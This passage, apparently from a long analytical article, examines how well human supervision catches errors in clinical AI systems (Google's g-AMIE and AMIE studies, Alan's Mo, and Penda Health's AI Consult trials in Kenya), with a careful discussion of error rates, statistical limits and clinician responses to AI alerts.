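But the reviewer left other gaps in the message. It recommended a drug to reduce stomach acid without giving its name or dose. It advised Amy to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not mention ibuprofen, a common cause of stomach ulcers, which she had told g-AMIE she took for headaches. The physician assistant or nurse practitioner who saw the same fictional patient wrote a plan telling her to avoid that class of painkillers.

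g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at about the same rate as the clinicians' notes, and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected them. Reviewers can catch such errors by comparing the note with what the patient typed in the transcript. A missing warning about ibuprofen is harder to catch because there is no wrong sentence to check. Raters often found that plans failed to send patients for more urgent or in-person care when they should have, whoever wrote them.

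Reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's differential diagnosis were much less successful. Raters judged that the edits improved its quality in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), worsened it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The large number of unchanged scenarios should not count heavily against the reviewers, because many of g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good and the reviewers were right to leave those alone. The 13 scenarios in which the diagnosis got worse after review are more troubling.

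Raters approved of the reviewing doctor's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the doctor had edited the message badly, and in 6.7% that there was too little information to send any advice. Bad editing included both unnecessary changes and failures to fix a flawed message. Raters more often judged that the doctor should have sent the original message unchanged when g-AMIE had written it than when one of the clinicians had.

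The reviewers probably did better than that 50% suggests. Raters also graded each case as a whole, on a scale that reserves "poor" and "very poor" for cases with clinically significant errors that the reviewer failed to deal with properly. They gave those grades to 20% of g-AMIE's cases. By the scale's definitions, the reviewer made a correct decision in the other 80%, which is hard to reconcile with an approval rate of 50%. The most likely explanation is that raters often agreed with sending a message but wanted different wording. A failure rate of one in five is still high for a safety check, and every reviewer in the study had supervised clinicians before.

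The same scale gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers corrected significant errors. Raters gave 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases a favourable grade. If that means "good" or "excellent", 11.7% were "fair", the grade for a significant error that the reviewer corrected. On that reading, reviewers corrected the error in about seven of the 19 cases that had a significant one. The same calculation gives 18 of 39 for the early-career doctors and 19 of 34 for the other clinicians. These numbers are too small to establish that g-AMIE's errors were harder to catch, and the reviewers may have introduced some of the errors themselves.

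### Why the edits helped so little

Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that g-AMIE wrote too much. Its notes took longer to review than the clinicians' notes, and the seven reviewers the researchers interviewed afterwards found editing mentally demanding. A tired reviewer may miss a serious omission in a long note. Reviewers also often shortened the notes by deleting the reasons for the differential diagnosis, which may have led raters to score them lower. However, the researchers found no significant relationship between the length of a note and its ratings.

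Another possible reason is that the task was unfamiliar. The reviewers had general instructions but no training in this kind of work. The screen did not show whether the patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic. Some reviewers edited the text with billing or other clinicians in mind, while a rater might have judged it only as advice to a patient. The reviewers also wanted options that the screen did not offer, such as calling the patient back, booking a test or sending an ambulance.

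These difficulties surely made the results worse, but something about g-AMIE's drafts must have mattered too. The reviewers used the same screen, with the same lack of training, for all three groups, yet their edits improved the diagnosis in 20.0% of the early-career doctors' cases and 16.7% of the other clinicians' cases, but only 6.7% of g-AMIE's.

The simplest possible explanation is that they were better to begin with. If a differential diagnosis is already rated near the maximum, almost any change in its rating will be downward, including one caused by a rater's inconsistency. Vedadi and colleagues mention this possibility, known as regression towards the mean. It could account for much of the difference between the groups even if the reviewers were equally skilled with all of them.

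The raters' preferences add to the uncertainty. Only one rater judged each case, and two competent doctors can disagree about whether an extra test is careful or wasteful. Vedadi and colleagues also cite emergency room research in which agreement between raters fell sharply when scribes, rather than doctors, wrote the notes. Raters used to short notes may not reliably recognize a good long one. Still, if taste were the only problem, edits should by chance have raised ratings about as often as they lowered them, at least where the original rating could move in either direction.

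The remaining explanation is that the reviewers often could not tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The study cannot settle this, because the reviewers never diagnosed the same patients on their own. They had more experience than the doctors who got 53.3% right, but they may still have been less accurate than g-AMIE, which got 81.7% right. If so, replacing its diagnoses with their own would often make things worse, as the earlier calculation of joint accuracy predicts. This fits the finding that the reviewers corrected false statements well but diagnoses poorly, since a reviewer can correct an invented symptom just by reading the transcript carefully, but can correct a diagnosis only by being right when g-AMIE is wrong.

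Probably several of these things happened together. A better test would mix drafts containing known serious errors with sound ones, and would have the reviewers diagnose some of the patients unaided. The researchers could then measure separately how often review corrects a wrong diagnosis and how often it makes a correct one wrong.

g-AMIE's reviewers started from a finished draft, and it might also help if they committed to their own diagnosis first. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors answered written cases before they read AMIE's answer. They then revised their differential diagnosis in 32.3% of cases and their management plan in 38.2%. Over half of the revised plans changed the scans the doctor wanted, often by replacing a vague request with a specific one. Consultants, the most senior group, changed their differential in 26% of cases. But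 the number of revisions does not show how many were improvements, and working up each case first would use some of the time that g-AMIE is supposed to save.

### Does the doctor "retain accountability"?

Vedadi and colleagues write that the reviewing doctor "retains accountability of the clinical decision". *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google's own summary of the work, describes the arrangement as "ensuring patient safety".

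A doctor can be accountable by having the power to prevent a mistake or by having to answer for it later. Review before release gives the doctor considerable power to prevent mistakes, but g-AMIE's reviewers could not examine the patient or ask a quick question. A reviewer who wants to know whether Amy still takes ibuprofen must either guess or hold back the whole message and request another consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might have made different decisions if the screen had let them collect information directly from the patient.

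The patients were actors, so nobody in the study faced real consequences for mistakes. Telling doctors to imagine being responsible is a weak substitute for the possibility of a lawsuit or losing a licence. Real responsibility might make doctors more careful, which would be good for patients but take longer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, a small trial of AI-drafted reports on chronic illness, doctors who had to check everything reported no significant time saving, though they changed only about 8.3% of the text on average. g-AMIE's 40% time saving could disappear in the same way.

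The claim about accountability therefore describes how Google intends the system to work, and the experiment did not test it. The experiment did test whether the doctor's approval protects patients, and the results do not support "ensuring patient safety". A doctor who signs a message with an uncorrected error may well be accountable for it, but that does not protect the patient who follows the advice.

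The rural doctor would be in a worse position with Wilson's disease, because many of this study's scenarios involved conditions a primary care doctor could be expected to know.

### Limits and later studies

The study used only 60 scenarios, each with a known answer, and they were not representative of the patients who come to a real clinic. An actor who has learned a script may give clearer answers than someone who is frightened or in pain. Nobody could examine a patient, and typing put the clinicians at a disadvantage because g-AMIE can produce long, sympathetic replies without effort. The clinicians also had no training in the workflow, and Stutz and Harris warn against taking the results as evidence that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work.

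Google has since tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on its use at a Boston clinic, where a clinician watched each conversation live. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a newer research system that would help patients directly under a physician's authority. It can use live audio and video as well as text, and one program monitors the conversation to keep the program that talks to the patient within safe limits.

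The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that the newer system took part in a simulation with 20 scenarios and 120 telemedicine visits. It corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination. Experienced doctors did better overall, particularly at spotting critical warning signs. g-AMIE had done better on warning signs than the people it was compared with, but they consulted by typing, and the doctors among them were early in their careers.

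Results published in August 2026 are more favourable to the AI. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* reports that AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of simulated video consultations, compared with 77% for primary care doctors, and that conversations took about the same time in both groups. The text-only format is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss g-AMIE's diagnostic results. But these figures do not show whether a reviewing doctor would catch the 9% of first diagnoses that were wrong.

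## The Boston clinic study with a doctor watching live

g-AMIE's reviewers read each case only after the conversation had ended, and the patients were actors. From April to November 2025, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, tried AMIE with real patients while a doctor watched every conversation. They reported the results in March 2026 in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

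The patients had booked urgent-care visits at the hospital's primary care practice for non-emergency problems. They chatted with AMIE by text from their own computers up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised it so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps the clinician might consider. g-AMIE was not allowed to give possible diagnoses or suggest next steps. One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 of them attended their visit.

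### Two layers of supervision

Seven specialists in internal medicine shared the job of supervising the chats. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor watched with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat on any of four grounds:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the chat
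- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end it

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered any concerns and corrected AMIE's mistakes.

A different clinician then received the transcript and an automatic summary before seeing the patient at the visit. This clinician was usually a senior doctor, but 26 of the 100 patients had appointments with residents (doctors still in training) and 12 with nurse practitioners. Residents settled their plans with a senior doctor, but the researchers sent the transcript only to the resident.

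The supervisor could spot a false statement or a missing question while the patient was still there to answer, but could not examine the patient. The clinician at the visit had the medical record, could order tests and could examine patients who came in person. But by then the patient might have spent five days thinking about AMIE's list of diagnoses.

The researchers did not show the clinicians the reasoning that AMIE generated between messages, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. When the researchers analysed it later, they found that AMIE grew more confident during a conversation whether or not its first diagnosis was right. A supervisor who could see AMIE's confidence would therefore have learned little about when to step in.

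### What the supervisors caught

No supervisor stopped a chat. According to the March paper, supervisors addressed patients three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

The Lancet has since published the study, and press reports of that version give a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* both report one hallucination (a false statement by the AI) and five cases in which supervisors added clinical information. If those were six different patients, supervisors contributed something in about 6% of chats.

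The number of stops therefore depends a lot on how the study was set up. A supervisor who can speak to the patient in a few minutes has little reason to interrupt for anything less than immediate danger. Without that conversation at the end, some of the six might have led to a stop, or the patient might have left without the information.

Omissions may have been harder to catch. Other doctors later rated every transcript and marked AMIE's questions about family history as inadequate in four of the 98 cases. None of the three remarks in the March paper was about family history. This is understandable, because the supervisors' main job was to watch for danger.

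### What zero stops in 100 chats can prove

If each chat has a probability r of needing to be stopped, the chance of no stops in 100 chats is (1 − r)^100. If r is 1%, that chance is 37%, so a study of this size would often have no stops even if one chat in a hundred needed one. If r is 3%, the chance falls to about 5%, the usual cut-off in medical statistics. The result is therefore good evidence against rates above about 3%, but not against lower ones.

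More generally, if none of n patients has had an event, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). It works well when n is above 30. The Boston practice had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44 patients. To show that fewer than one chat in 1,000 needs stopping, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

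Even the 3% limit holds only if all 100 chats tested the same system. After the first 50, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because its replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the limit for the Flash version alone, based on 50 chats, is about 6%.

The calculation also covers only the chats that a supervisor would stop, and supervisors might not stop every dangerous one. If they recognised only half of the dangerous chats, the limit on dangerous chats would also be 6%. The later ratings are somewhat reassuring. Three doctors read each transcript, and their median rating for how well AMIE looked after the patient's welfare was the highest possible in 96 of 98 cases and never unfavourable. Some of these raters had supervised other patients' chats, so they were not completely independent, but they and the supervisors are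 unlikely to have all missed something obvious.

### Patients missing from the study

The 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. These are some of the patients whose chats a supervisor would be most likely to stop. No patient in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send such a patient there.

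Of the 114 people who started the study, two wanted help with something other than the reason in their booking. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health, and the researchers removed both from the study. A clinic that routinely used AMIE could not rely on the booking system to keep such patients out.

The supervision also kept some people out, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen on a video call. About 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Patients also had to have English as their main language. About half of the participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent-care visits in that period.

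Participants knew that a doctor was watching. The researchers think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. A patient alone at home might well challenge it this way, which can make a language model's answers less safe.

### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the top three in 75% and first in 56%. Patients who took the first item as the answer would have been wrong in 44% of cases, which is a good reason for AMIE to present its list as something to discuss.

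No test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and it was often just the opinion of the clinician at the visit, who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE was partly being graded against its own suggestions. However, AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, so this influence cannot explain most of the result.

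AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers did not show to patients or their clinicians. Raters compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say this was to be expected because the clinicians had the medical record, could examine the patient and knew how their clinic worked.

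AMIE's plans and the clinicians' were similar overall, but raters gave unfavourable marks for safety to two of AMIE's plans and for appropriateness to four. They gave none of the clinicians' plans unfavourable marks on either measure. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. They still matter for supervision, because a supervisor is there to catch the occasional bad plan.

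The raters may also have had some idea whose work they were reading. They guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

### What clinicians and patients thought

The second layer of supervision was less complete than the first. Clinicians returned a survey for 60 of the 98 visits, and for 16 of those they had no chance to read the transcript or summary, so they are known to have read AMIE's report before only 44 visits. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. A clinician who had not read it could still diagnose the patient properly, but would not know what AMIE had told the patient unless the patient mentioned it.

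For the 44 visits where they had read it, clinicians said:

| Clinician's answer | Visits (of 44) |
|---|---|
| The chat helped them prepare | 33 |
| They trusted the information from it | 28 |
| It probably or definitely changed what they did | 25 |
| It was somewhat unhelpful | 4 |
| It was somewhat harmful | 1 |

The survey did not establish whether the 25 changes were improvements. In interviews, supervisors warned about anchoring, in which a clinician settles on the first diagnosis suggested and does not look hard enough for others. The wrong-advice experiments suggest this risk is real, and AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in nearly half of cases.

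According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the clinician who reported harm feared that the mention of lymphoma, a type of cancer, had made the patient anxious. A supervisor could stop a chat if the patient became very distressed, but such anxiety can also grow in the days before the visit, when no one is monitoring the patient.

In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study said that AMIE let them spend the visit checking a history instead of collecting one, and that patients arrived with their thoughts organized. They compared its transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice, once when the transcript arrived and again before clinic.

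Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after the visit. Most said they would be happy to use AMIE again. But fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. They gave these answers just after a doctor had gone over the chat with them, so some of the goodwill may have been for the doctor.

### No comparison group, and a doctor for every chat

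Every patient in the study used AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that without a comparison group, the study cannot measure any benefit over ordinary care. The researchers cannot tell whether AMIE made visits shorter or patients healthier. They also cannot tell how much the supervisors improved safety, because every chat was supervised. Leaving real patients unsupervised would be hard to justify at this stage, but researchers could plant errors in chats with actors, as in the wrong-advice experiments.

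Live supervision on this scale takes a lot of doctors' time. A doctor had to help some patients set up the screen sharing, watch the whole chat and then talk to the patient. A second clinician then saw the patient at the clinic. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list. A doctor who is present throughout could take the history instead. The researchers call live supervision resource-intensive. It makes sense as a precaution in early research, but in routine use it would make a shortage of doctors worse.

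### Alan's Mo

Alan, a French health insurer, uses less of doctors' time to supervise its chat assistant, Mo. A general practitioner must rate Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Patients can choose to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. A doctor who thinks a reply is unsafe can hide it, but must then take over the conversation. When the chat ends, the doctor reads all of it and contacts the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

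The doctor can step in at any time, but may end up reviewing messages only after the patient has read them. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mo typically replied in about 12 seconds and patients in about a minute. Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so a chat could be over in five or six minutes, before the first rating was due. A patient could read a wrong message and act on it before a doctor hid it. The compulsory contact afterwards makes the patient more likely to hear of the mistake soon.

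Lizée and colleagues studied the service for three weeks in autumn 2024. They offered Mo at random in about half of 926 suitable conversations, and 298 patients completed a chat with it. Doctors approved of 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages, rated 45 poor and hid three. The doctors judged no conversation dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who had only a doctor (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), though only 20% of patients gave ratings.

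Alan claims in its summary that no conversation raised safety concerns, "thanks to their supervision". That is hard to reconcile with the flagged conversation. The study had no group using Mo without a doctor, so it cannot show how much the supervision helped. The doctors who graded Mo also supervised it for Alan, which paid for the research.

If the three hidden messages came from different patients, doctors had to take over in about one chat in 100. If the Boston system had needed stopping just as often, its supervisors would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no stops.

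## The Kenyan trial of an AI that checks clinical officers

With g-AMIE and Mo, a doctor checks what the AI has written. In a chain of Kenyan clinics, a clinician examines the patient and writes the notes, and a tool called AI Consult checks the clinician's work. The clinician still makes the final decision, including whether to act on the tool's objections.

### Clinics run by clinical officers

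Penda Health, a social enterprise, has 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They are open day and night and handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine instead of a medical degree. Officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

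Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. But officers tended to consult it on difficult cases and skip it when a case looked familiar, so an officer who was confident but wrong was unlikely to get its advice.

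Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run during every visit. Each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends the record without the patient's name to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines. The reply comes back in one of three colours:

- green for no concerns, which appears as a tick
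- yellow for moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore
- red for critical safety concerns, which appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing

An officer can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. The patient does not see the screen.

Penda first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for a red alert was also hard to set, because officers who see too many alerts begin to ignore them.

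### A baby with a cold

Njeri told Michigan Public about one visit. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

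Njeri could listen to the heart herself, so she did not need to know how GPT-4o had arrived at its suggestion. Unlike a diagnosis alone, an alert that recommends a simple check gives the clinician a way to get new evidence. For the woman with the tremor, an alert suggesting a urine copper test would be much easier to act on safely than one proposing penicillamine.

Alerts are often less useful than this. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and says the rest are seldom wrong.

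### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A group of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

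After a month to get used to the tool, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than officers without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. By this standard, treatment was still seriously flawed in about half of the visits where officers had the tool.

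The standard may have been strict, and the doctors often disagreed about how to apply it. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this does not favour either group and is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

The notes are a more likely source of bias. The doctors saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to fill in what is missing. An officer who always asks how long a fever has lasted, but rarely writes it down, might start recording it after a few alerts and would then seem to take better histories. This explanation fits the 32% fall in history-taking errors, the largest drop in any category. Better note-taking explains the drop in wrong main diagnoses less convincingly, although a fuller note can make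 the same diagnosis look better supported.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the 108 doctors and helped analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. These interests are unlikely to have affected the scores much, because the doctors did not know which group they were rating, but they could have affected what the researchers chose to measure and emphasise.

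In the first weeks, officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was similar in the group without AI Consult, where the software ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda then began to coach officers, and told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% with the AI and stayed at about 40% without it. The fall in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and reached 13% after the coaching began.

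Coaching made the tool more effective, but it also made it harder for officers to disagree freely. An officer may reject any alert, but managers count the rejections. This would do little harm if the alerts were nearly always right, but doctors in the study found a meaningful diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, and in 21% where it was green. A red alert could therefore be a false alarm, and an officer prone to automation bias might wrongly take a green tick as proof that the diagnosis was sound.

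Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the software's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. It hardly changed among the others. The officers with the tool may have become better clinicians, or just better at writing notes that do not trigger alerts.

### The randomised trial

In the first study, Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The staff got answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

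Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients much more thoroughly. They randomly assigned 103 officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases met the definition.

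This trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had no role in designing or analyzing the trial, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease. Both said that the difference was not statistically significant.

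The likeliest reason for the contradiction is that the researchers randomised officers and not patients, so the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the AI group had more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its total would look worse even if the AI helped at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

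| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The AI reduced failures at both clinics, but its combined failure rate was higher because two-thirds of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Adjustment largely corrects for this by comparing officers at the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, whatever tool they use.

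The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is uncertain, with an interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial makes a halving of failures unlikely, but there may have been a smaller benefit or none.

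The paper's summary also describes the AI's assistance as safe. Fourteen patients with the AI and 17 without it went to hospital or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With such small numbers, the true odds of hospitalization or death could be anywhere from 70% lower with the AI to nearly twice as high. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

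The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the AI had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, 71% for their treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of their notes. All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI cost about four US cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

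Agweyu and colleagues had the panel review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Bad advice cannot explain most of the refusals. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, so even if officers had refused all of them, they would account for less than a fifth of the 232 refusals. The panel also judged 716 responses unjustified. Officers complied fully in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the unjustified responses they followed only part of the advice or none.

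The earlier calculation about reviewers also applies to officers' final decisions. The AI gave about 22 sound suggestions for every unsafe one. An officer who rejected 5% of the sound suggestions would lose about 46 of them, which is more than the 42 unsafe ones that a perfect reviewer could stop, although one wrong drug could still do more harm than dozens of missed suggestions.

The panel's 28.4% figure is weaker evidence about the officers than it seems, because the panel saw only the records, while the officers had met the patients. A patient may have been unable to pay for a test, refused it or already gone home. A child whose numbers looked worrying may have been playing happily. Officers do not always write these things down, especially when they see five or six patients an hour. The panel also read the AI's advice before judging the officer's response, and a sensible recommendation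 could make any departure from it look careless.

Partial compliance is especially hard to interpret. In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked blood results that showed anaemia. AI Consult recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause of the anaemia, considering iron tests and including the anaemia in the treatment plan. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. An officer who added this diagnosis but skipped the iron tests would have corrected the main mistake while following only part of the advice.

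Some alerts are also about the record more than the patient. Penda deliberately had the system show a red alert when vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, were missing. An officer who took a temperature but forgot to enter it would appear in the record to have ignored sound advice, with little effect on the patient's care.

Earlier research on the button-operated version had suggested that officers may be more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) the recommendations made it at least partly into the final record. By the researchers' count, officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

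The two percentages may reflect officers sticking to their first plan rather than preferring bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. Officers who kept their first plan would therefore seem to accept harmful advice and reject helpful advice. In such cases the AI fails to catch an error and gives false reassurance, but it does not introduce a new error.

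Officers in the trial kept full responsibility for their patients. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so officers and Penda were the main safeguards against bad advice in ordinary use. When the researchers asked patients for consent, they told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

The panel rated diagnoses and plans clearly higher when officers had the AI, but any benefit to patients was too small or uncertain to measure. This gap may arise partly because the panel, as in the first study, judged decisions from written records, which the AI helps officers complete. The researchers found little improvement in specific decisions. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, the panel judged antibiotic decisions correct in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it, a difference that could easily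 be due to chance. Rates of newly diagnosed high blood pressure and of malnutrition diagnoses in children were also similar. These groups were too small to disprove the panel's ratings, but the results suggest that decisions improved less than the notes did.

Treatment failures were also rare, with only 196 in the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They say failures were less common than expected, but the rate without the AI was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for. The bigger problem was the assumption that advice on a screen could halve the rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda gets roughly that many visits in four months, but researchers would have to get consent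 from every patient and phone them afterwards.

Many of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer did. About 60% had an infection or a fever, and Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves. Avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a better decision, but the patient is likely to be well in two weeks either way.

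Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of some of the most valuable corrections. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and his parents might have told a researcher on day 14 that he was fine. The trial would then have counted a missed heart defect as a success. A two-week follow-up can also miss the harm from anaemia and high blood pressure, which can develop over months or years.

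The tool could help only when officers acted on its advice, and the trial added no incentives for them to do so. Earlier coaching by Penda's managers had halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. A trial with the same coaching might have found a larger effect, but it would have tested the coaching as well as the software.

The comparison group also gave unusually good care. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, and Korom and colleagues report that an older system of fixed reminders, along with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Some officers in the comparison group had probably also used the button-operated version in 2024, and anything they learned from it would have improved their care during the trial. AI Consult might do more in a public clinic with fewer resources, if the clinic has working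 computers and the tests and drugs the alerts recommend.

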